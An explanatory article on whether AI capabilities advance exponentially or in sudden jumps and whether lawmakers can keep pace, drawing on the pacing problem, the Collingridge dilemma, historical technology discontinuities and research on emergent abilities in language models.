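# Rapid AI progress and whether policymakers can keep up with sudden capability gains

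## The argument and its terms

Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, governments have been trying to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) as the technology changes. A recurring argument in debates about those rules is that AI improves exponentially and in sudden leaps, while lawmakers and regulators move slowly and know too little to keep up. People use this argument to call for emergency legislation, better-staffed agencies and sometimes entirely new kinds of regulation.

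The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. They also track training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double.

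What sounds like a single claim is at least five, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others:

- Each new model builds on the ones before it.
- Gains come in bursts, with quieter stretches between them.
- Over the long run the trend is exponential.
- Making law takes longer than making models.
- Legislators and officials lack the expertise to follow what is happening.

Even the claims about technology are less closely related than they seem. Progress can build on earlier work without being exponential, as when a bricklayer adds the same number of bricks to a wall each day. Growth is exponential only if each gain is proportional to what is already there. Writers on AI policy choose among these claims, and their choice changes what they ask governments to do.

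### Three versions

Three American law professors make the most urgent version of the argument. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024) wrote *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* days after OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored up to 87.5 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, where an earlier model had scored 5 percent. They concluded from that leap that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was inevitable and that regulators had to act immediately. They argue that people keep underestimating AI because human intuition is linear and the technology "follows exponential curves". They also describe a feedback loop in which cheaper hardware lets developers train larger models and test new designs, which in turn give them ideas for better hardware.

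Exponential growth bias, a term Frazier and colleagues borrow from psychology, explains why people underrate a steady trend that they could have calculated, but not why someone who did the calculation would have missed o3. Frazier and colleagues attribute the leap to a new training method, "a whole new vehicle", which makes it a departure from the earlier trend and weak evidence about where that trend was heading. They also grant that nobody yet knew how good o3 was at helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. They fall back on the claim that o3 shows capabilities will keep racing ahead regardless, which is again an inference from one benchmark.

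In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (August 2024), Leicht worried about a lull in AI progress. Progress might stall because investors lose patience with unprofitable models, or because researchers have to switch to a different technical approach. Politicians would then relax, industry would press for lighter rules, and advocates who had warned of fast-growing dangers would seem to have raised a false alarm. Meanwhile, computing power would keep getting cheaper and AI products would keep spreading through workplaces. Once progress resumed, developers could draw on all that unused computing power at once (an "overhang"), and customers would adopt the new models much faster than the old ones.

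To show how large such an overhang could get, Leicht asks readers to imagine that language models had arrived when computing power was a hundred times more cost-efficient. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a hundredfold gain takes about 13 years, and a two-year stall yields only a factor of two. Falling prices alone would therefore produce an "explosive" recovery only after a long plateau, though he also counts energy supply and trained people among the resources that accumulate. His remedy, which assumes that funding can fix officials' lack of knowledge, is to give regulators expertise, access and tools, since these stay useful whether progress stalls or speeds up.

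By June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI developer, was arguing that AI advances faster than political institutions respond. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares those institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In the several years Congress can take to pass a law, he writes, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He worries that the steps policymakers are now taking are at least a year behind.

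His forecast rests on scaling laws, which he says predict exponential growth in general cognitive ability. Strictly, those laws predict error, and it takes separate evidence to show that lower error leads to a useful or dangerous skill. Leicht describes the same relation more soberly, saying that developers must buy increasingly expensive computing power just to keep the gains linear. The two can both be right, because whether growth is exponential depends on what is measured and in what unit.

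Amodei also has an interest in the outcome because he runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alongside his essay, the company published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and it intends to spend substantial money on its policy work. Describing AI as immensely powerful helps Anthropic sell its models, and a company that drafts rules can draft them to suit itself. However, the rules would bind Anthropic too, and Amodei concedes that governments often have good reason to be slow. His essay is informed, but its claims need checking against outside measurements.

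### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The claim is much older than ChatGPT. Marchant's chapter in a standard text, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), quotes the US Office of Technology Assessment making the same complaint in 1986.

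Marchant argues that lawmakers write statutes as if circumstances will not change, and that the institutions that could revise those statutes are themselves slowing down. His "textbook example" of the first problem is the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, in which Congress tied a series of increasingly strict duties for the states to one particular ozone limit. The statute also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the series of duties no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. The failure came from the drafting rather than the pace of science, because Congress had itself scheduled the reviews but wrote the duties as if the limit would never change.

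The slowdown has several causes. Legislators tend to act in short windows, often after a disaster, and may then leave a statute alone for decades. In 1958, for example, Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, and Congress updated the law in 1996. Agencies also need more and more analysis for a rule to survive in court.

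This is uneven evidence for a general law of lag. Marchant calls his examples anecdotal and adds quotations from experts who share the worry. One of his signs of accelerating technology is that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years for 250 years. That is steady exponential growth, in which the number added each year rises but the percentage rate stays the same. He also grants that delay can help. He thought regulating nanotechnology in 2011 would have been premature, and he notes that American judges and juries had to decide whether silicone breast implants were safe before researchers had adequate data. Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, likewise describes a deliberate lag, in which regulators wait for a technology to mature.

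"Faster" also depends on what is being measured. In *We need to address the 'pacing problem'*, written a little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, Frazier used the speed of adoption: electricity took 30 years to reach a tenth of households, and the internet took about five. The speed of adoption differs from the speed at which models improve, and a government could keep up with one but not the other. There is also no agreed standard for keeping up. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* argues that claims of a widening gap remain vague without a definition of adequate regulation. It is easier to compare the dates when a capability became visible, when officials noticed it, and when a binding rule took effect.

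The claim about expertise has the least support. Frazier complains of a Congress run by "expert fundraisers more so than expert policymakers", and Karanai Margan writes that change exceeds regulators' capacity to comprehend it "by a very large margin", but neither offers a measurement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, describes immense uncertainty about future risks among developers too. Amodei admits that under a fixed list of safety requirements, most of the effort is likely to go to things that matter little while some of the biggest risks are missed, and that Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary rules.

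No amount of training for officials would remove all of the difficulty. David Collingridge described the part that would remain in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his explanation that while a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that control is costly by then partly because some groups have an interest in the technology continuing.

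The dilemma would hold for a slow technology too, but speed makes it worse by shortening the time between learning of a harm and being stuck with it. In Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024, which fits the early half of the dilemma, Anthropic expected dangerous models, could not say what form the danger would take, and settled on disclosure rules. Collingridge's own answer was more about correcting mistakes than foreseeing them. Genus and Stirling find that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his arguments. They draw attention to his advice to keep several technical options open and to prefer "corrigible" decisions, ones that people can correct when they turn out badly.

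### Exponential growth and sudden change

Steady exponential growth is relatively easy to plan for. Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every seven months and that a bill takes three years to become law. Its drafters can calculate at the start that the measure will be about 35 times higher when the law takes effect, and they can write for that level. Amodei claims that his own side had this foresight ("We could see clearly where the exponential was going"). If he is right, governments could have seen the trend too, and they failed because they didn't pay attention to it.

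The forecast is still fragile. With a doubling time of five months, the figure after three years is nearly 150, so a modest error in the rate produces a fourfold error in the result. Regular measurement would reveal an error in the trend early, but it would not give warning of a result that breaks with the trend. A law written for the predicted level would be out of date as soon as such a result appeared.

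A jump is a result well above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. The definition follows AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that measures each discontinuity by how many years early the progress came.

People also use "discontinuous" for a change of slope, a lasting change in the rate of progress without a break in level. For example, the doubling time might fall from seven months to four and stay there. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts both a step in capability and a step in its rate of change as discontinuities, which is reasonable when the question is whether AI will enter a new mode of growth. The difference matters to a legislature because a jump happens once, while a steeper slope makes each later forecast wrong by more than the last. The rate can also keep rising, with each doubling shorter than the one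 before, and *Jolting Technologies (2025)* formally defines growth whose rate accelerates.

Surprises can also come from threshold effects, which are sudden changes in what a system can do or cause while the underlying measure rises smoothly. For example, a river rising two centimetres an hour does not flood the town behind a wall until it reaches the top. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes safeguards that suit one level of technology and quickly become insufficient at the next, and stresses that the analysis needs no discontinuous jump in capability. Amodei's history of the past few years largely fits this pattern. Ability grew along a predictable curve, but officials who looked only at present uses saw something like "the latest consumer app" until models became a serious threat to cybersecurity. A better estimate of the growth rate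 helps with a threshold effect only if somebody also knows where the threshold is.

### Measuring a jump

The size of a jump can be measured by how long the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example with a linear trend. A measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the development came 95 years early.

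When the trend is exponential, equal stretches of time bring equal ratios, and the calculation runs on doublings:

size of the jump = log2(actual / predicted) × doubling time

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the actual value to the predicted one gives the number of doublings between them. For example, suppose a quantity doubles every 7 months and the trend predicts 60 for today. If researchers measure 240, the ratio is 4, which is two doublings, so the result is 14 months ahead of the trend.

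The answer depends on the accuracy of both the trend and the measurement. If the true value could be half or twice the measured 240, the lead could be anywhere from 7 to 21 months. AI Impacts therefore uses the word "robust" only for clear departures from a well-established trend. The formula also works only on a scale with no upper limit. A percentage score cannot keep doubling past 100, so a jump on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI cannot be converted directly into months.

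Only later results can show whether one early result is a one-time jump or the start of faster growth. If progress jumps ahead by 14 months once and then continues at the old rate, new models stay 14 months ahead of the old trend. If the doubling time has instead fallen from seven months to four, the lead grows by nine months each year. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts researchers keep the old trend after one surprise and adopt a faster one after two in a row. By that rule, the o3 score gave Frazier and colleagues reason to re-examine the trend but not enough evidence to establish a new one.

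## Sudden advances in earlier technologies

Whether a government should expect sudden advances in AI depends partly on how often they have occurred in other technologies. That frequency is a base rate, a starting estimate that evidence about AI can raise or lower. Between about 2015 and 2019, researchers at AI Impacts collected past cases to roughly estimate this rate.

### Counting the jumps

The researchers began with around ninety suggestions, gathered from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on their website, and a search of Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a metric, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day with Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Their choice depended heavily on what data they could find. They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

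At each data point, they then estimated the trend from the earlier points. They assumed the trend was linear or exponential unless the data clearly followed some other curve, and favored the exponential when in doubt. They calculated the growth rate from the first and last points of their chosen period, without fitting a line through the points in between. They then calculated how many years each advance would have taken at that rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed, so a technology that stalls for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in a single advance does not count as having jumped.

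A lead of at least ten years counted as substantial, and one of at least a hundred years as large. A researcher then judged which jumps were robust, excluding points that stood far above a trend based on sparse or noisy data.

AI Impacts found ten events that produced a robust jump of more than a century on at least one metric, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust ones. Because one event can show up in several trends, these 63 events account for 88 jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one large, robust jump, while 18 contained no jump of even ten years. Large, robust jumps were rare, averaging about one per thousand years of data in a trend, but they made up about 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend.

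### Explosives, ships and Atlantic crossings

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. That ratio rose from 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A rough calculation from these figures gives about 5,600 years if the earlier trend was exponential and about three million if it was linear. The ratio had reached 5 million by 1960 (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

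The cost of explosive power shows no such break. AI Impacts found no clear progress on that metric, though it calls the evidence weak. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that wartime nuclear weapons cost about as much per unit of explosive power as conventional bombs, and that by 1950 attacking with them was roughly ten times cheaper than firebombing. Someone tracking only the cost of explosives would have had little reason to think anything unusual happened in 1945.

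When the steamship Great Eastern was launched in 1858, it had roughly six times the volume of the next largest ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with Royal Navy battleships, because no long-run size data exist for ships in general. The comparison is reasonable, since the world's largest ship three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest. If the naval trend was exponential, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of it by tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead by weight.

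However, the naval data fit a hyperbola better. On this curve, growth accelerates until the predicted size becomes infinite, here in about 1869. Each doubling of tonnage takes seven-eighths of the time remaining before that date. The Great Eastern is then only 11 years ahead of the curve by tonnage, or 13 by weight. No ship launched in 1858 could have been further ahead of the curve, because it predicts ships of any size by 1869.

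So the 400-year jump disappears if the trend is fitted with a hyperbola, but ship sizes soon fell behind that curve. The exponential implies that a ship with the Great Eastern's tonnage was due in 2274, and the hyperbola implies 1869 at the latest. Other builders exceeded the Great Eastern's length in 1899 and its gross tonnage in 1901. A forecast made in 1857 would have been centuries too late using the exponential and decades too early using the hyperbola.

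The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that their speed did not affect the transatlantic record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' first aircraft, in 1903, could reach about 30 miles per hour, which the record ocean liner averaged in 1909. With enough range, the aircraft would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Because of this threshold effect, steady gains in range made years of progress in speed affect the record all at once.

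In 1957, intercontinental missiles put the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of trend. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel extremely fast to cover that distance. Grace points out that someone who plotted rocket speeds beside aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump. Officials who watched only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning, because the first rockets to appear in that record broke it.

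### What caused the large jumps

Thresholds explain several of the ten advances, including nuclear weapons in part, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Nuclear weapons also drew on a newly discovered source of energy and on the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The Great Eastern seems to have owed more to the ambition of its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel. By Grace's account, it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it and it was used to lay telegraph cable.

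Ship size is typical of the measures that jumped. AI Impacts classes it as a product feature, meaning something desirable that is not the product's main purpose. Sixteen of the trends were of this kind, and they contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and they contained only two jumps, neither large. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. With only six trends in the second group, the pattern is little more than plausible.

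Many of the jumps also came with a change in the rate of progress. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but around the jump of 1987 the rate increased to 5.7 degrees a year. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change of rate at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, one surprising result is a reason to watch closely for faster growth, even though AI Impacts' rule of thumb is to assume the old trend will continue until there is a second surprise.

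### Objections to the count

The researchers acknowledge that they went looking for jumps, and they treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The frequencies could also be too low in some respects, because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, they call jumps of more than ten years rare on "natural and desirable metrics".

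The results also depend on the choice of scale. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere measured the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts equally. The switch from sailing expeditions to liners and trains in 1870 was 740 or 1,986 years ahead, depending on the scale. A metric can also be very narrow. The first transatlantic telegraph put the speed of short messages more than 2,000 years ahead of trend, but it transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

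Some of the jumps came from sudden increases in spending. Commenters on Sempere's later post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, debated whether this was true of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 with ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the largest earlier one. One commenter argued that OpenAI had spent more to move along a known scaling law, so any break in the trend would have been a break in investment. Another replied that investment had also caused several of the jumps that AI Impacts had identified. The progress was equally sudden either way, but a planned increase in spending is much easier to forecast than a scientific surprise, unless the plan is secret.

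A more basic complaint is that these trend lines are drawn in hindsight. A reader commenting on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* says that nobody would have thought of drawing the line for explosive yields beforehand. A commenter on Sempere's post goes further, arguing that enough digging in archives can make almost any development look continuous. This commenter cares more about whether the effects were sudden for other large groups that had to make decisions, and asks whether progress in large ships looked continuous from Tokugawa Japan. A legislature today is in a similar position. A smooth trend that specialists have followed for years can still surprise it, and AI Impacts' count leaves out such surprises.

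### Sempere's prior

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, so by his count 24 percent of the technologies had a big discontinuity.

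To compare this with AI Impacts' results, he assumed that a closer look would confirm a third of the big discontinuities as large and robust. That leaves four technologies out of 50, which he rounded up to about 10 percent. For the technologies with a big discontinuity, he also calculated the average wait for the first one, leaving out printing and counting from no earlier than 1750. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1 percent per year for a technology that will eventually have one.

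Some evidence supports the assumed figure of one third. AI Impacts replied that eight technologies appeared in both projects, and that it had found large, robust jumps in three of them. But eight is a small sample, and Sempere admits that someone with his interests may see discontinuities too readily. AI Impacts also pointed out that his list mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms. A broad field has more places where a jump can occur. AI is a very broad field, so a jump somewhere within it is likely, but a jump on any particular measure that matters to a government is less likely.

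For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30 percent chance of a large, robust discontinuity, at about 2 percent per year if there is one at all. He says he did not raise it "in a principled way".

AI Impacts' sample included two measures of AI. The rating of the best chess program had no jump of ten years between 1984 and 2018, and neither did the accuracy of image recognition when the neural network AlexNet appeared in 2012, although that comparison uses only two years of earlier data. Ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves this fast. If a measure doubles every seven months, a result would have to be more than 140,000 times the predicted value to be ten years ahead. Grace mentions a chess result from 2008 that was four years ahead of trend. It isn't counted as a jump in the totals, but four years is longer than many bills take to become law. The historical rate of century-sized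 jumps is therefore weak evidence about how often smaller jumps could disrupt AI policy.

### Electronic components

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) examines much smaller advances, in electronic components. It uses about 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues to follow 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, the frontier is the best yearly 99th percentile reached so far. An advance is a rise in the frontier of more than about 26 percent from one usable year of data to the next, and an episode is an unbroken run of years with advances.

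Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8 percent) lasted a single year. Across 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first observation supplied an average of 79.3 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Components appear to improve in short bursts with quiet periods between them.

Much of this pattern could come from the definitions. The frontier can never fall, so a weak year appears as a flat stretch, and the threshold hides any gain below 26 percent. A capability that improved by a steady 20 percent a year would show no advances, while one that improved by 30 percent a year would show a single long episode. If every year had an independent 22 percent chance of an advance, 78 percent of episodes would last one year, so chance alone could also produce the main figure. The three-year windows all start with an advance, which guarantees a sizeable gain in the first year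 but not in the next two. Where data are missing, several years of progress can also look like one year's. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their measure creates steps, and that showing that progress really comes in bursts would require a comparison with models of smooth progress.

Their forecasting test, which covered 204 capabilities, is more informative. They first predicted advances from the past behaviour of the frontier alone, then added twenty facts about the surrounding market, including the number of competing manufacturers and how typical products were changing. The forecasts got worse in 15 of 19 test years. The average drop was 0.042 in a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. The expanded model was also overconfident. When it predicted a 20 to 30 percent chance of an advance, one followed only 10.7 percent of the time. Prices and sales figures might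 have helped, but the researchers had neither.

All of this is weak evidence about AI. Each component capability is one physical specification of a part already on sale, but a new AI model can improve at many tasks at once, and its developer may have it for months before anyone can buy it. The definition of an advance also doesn't suit AI. A measure of AI ability that doubles every seven months rises by 26 percent in about ten weeks, so in yearly data every year would count as an advance and the whole history would be a single episode.

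## Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in language models

Loss measures a language model's overall quality by how badly it predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word, part of a word or a digit). Scaling laws predict loss well, but since 2022 researchers have argued about whether anyone can also predict a model's individual skills.

### Smooth loss and abrupt skills

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that before paying for a larger model, a developer can calculate how far its loss (average prediction error) will fall but cannot tell which skills it will gain. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. Any one task is a very small part of what a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely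 moves.

Three-digit addition is a well-known example of an ability that seemed to appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 percent of the time. DeepMind's model Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 percent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent.

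Ganguli and colleagues also described a kind of surprise unrelated to a model's size. People can type anything into a language model, so a skill may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name, emergence, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. They collected dozens of examples and recorded the scale at which each appeared.

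| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out steps in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from written-out reasoning in math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
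| MMLU exam, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often believe falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The largest of these compute figures is about 28,000 times the smallest, so there was no single size at which models suddenly became capable. The last row also shows how flat scores can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, which succeeded at the task.

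An ability can also appear at a smaller scale than the table lists. On 14 tasks where the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 stayed near chance, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better, possibly because of its training data. Researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but others soon achieved similar behavior with 11 billion. A rule that covered only models trained with at least as much compute as the first model to show a dangerous ability could therefore miss later, smaller models that had it.

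These graphs plot performance against model size or compute, but legislators care about when abilities arrive. A rise that looks vertical against compute is sudden in time only if developers add compute quickly, and they did. *What We Don’t Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (Macgillivray, 2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 took about 66 times as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out less than three years earlier. At that rate, the roughly thirteenfold increase in compute that raised GPT-3's addition score from 8 to 80 percent would take less than two years.

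### The metric as the cause

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their explanation starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

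p = exp(−loss)

chance that all L tokens are right ≈ p^L

Here p is the probability that the model gets one token right. If the scorer gives credit only when all L tokens are right, the probability of getting credit is p^L. The table shows this probability for a ten-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
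| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model's score can rise from 11 to 90 percent when only perfect answers count, even though a count of wrong tokens would show that it was already mostly right before it improved. Weaker models may look incapable under the same scoring. A model that gets each token of a ten-token answer right half the time gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

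The same arithmetic also works backwards for three-digit addition. If each sum has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 percent, a much more gradual rise. This reconstruction is rough because errors in different digits are not independent, a limitation Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in their own formula.

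They tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact answers as correct, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they also found that even the small models got exact answers more often than chance.

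The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the reported examples came. Two metrics accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise. The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. The researchers also ran a more direct test on tasks where the model LaMDA had shown a jump in multiple-choice scores. The jump disappeared when they scored the probability that LaMDA gave to each option.

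The researchers also created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks suddenly seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images. Models that classify handwritten characters showed a similar effect when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right.

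### Does the jump go away?

The result reached the public in a stronger form than the paper supports. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Schaeffer discusses the worry that larger models will gain unpredictable abilities, and suggests that people can perhaps "put that particular concern about AI to bed". The paper says that large models might still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

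For many practical purposes, a metric that gives no partial credit is the right one. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Suppose a task has fifty steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete the task in about 8 percent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete it in about 61 percent. Real systems can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty. But gradual improvement on each step can still produce a threshold effect, a sudden change for people who rely on the task or have to defend against it.

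Measuring a model's accuracy on each step of a task can give warning of a sudden gain on the whole task. An official who learns that per-step accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 percent has reason to prepare, even if almost no attempts at the whole task have succeeded yet. But someone has to measure the steps, and knowing the model's loss alone may not be enough. Wei and colleagues found that on six of the BIG-Bench tasks they studied, loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. That improvement did not help them predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

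Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training and scored them on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Accuracy began to rise only after the loss fell below a certain level. The probability the models assigned to the right answer and a continuous measure of error showed the same turning point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the word length and vocabulary of a small model's output, changed abruptly at the same time.

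*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarizes another explanation, from some researchers who attribute supposedly new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and skill at learning a task from examples in the prompt. On this view, a larger model is better at understanding what a test requires, which may look like a new ability in the subject being tested.

A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps in ability but not all. It leaves open which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

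### Luck in training

Both sides mostly compared one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

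Zhao and colleagues trained models of each size with different random seeds. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some runs failing and others doing well. The share of successful runs rose mostly gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size would see roughly the same jump. Scores rose steadily with size for some seeds and jumped for others. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure of loss, so the metric alone had not created them.

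The experiments did show one abrupt threshold. Successful runs became possible once a model had three layers, or two of the parallel units called attention heads in each layer. Most runs succeeded only at a larger size. Waiting until an ability is typical would therefore mean missing the first models that have it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested this on existing language models. They scrambled the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, almost every run scored near zero. With 10 percent, the runs split into two groups, and with more than 20 percent, they all scored around or above what guessing would score. A model three times as large reached that level in every run with 10 percent exam questions.

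The models that scored near zero on the multiple-choice exam did far worse than guessing because they did not answer in the required format. Much of this jump therefore came from learning to choose one of the options, with little sign of new knowledge. It still shows that two training runs using the same recipe can end differently. Whether frontier models vary this much is unknown, because training one even a few dozen times would be extremely expensive.

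### Predicting a skill before training

Loss remains the easiest thing to forecast. To study scaling, Delphi's developers trained a series of openly released models at many sizes with one recipe. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a forecast that the developers registered in advance for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss.

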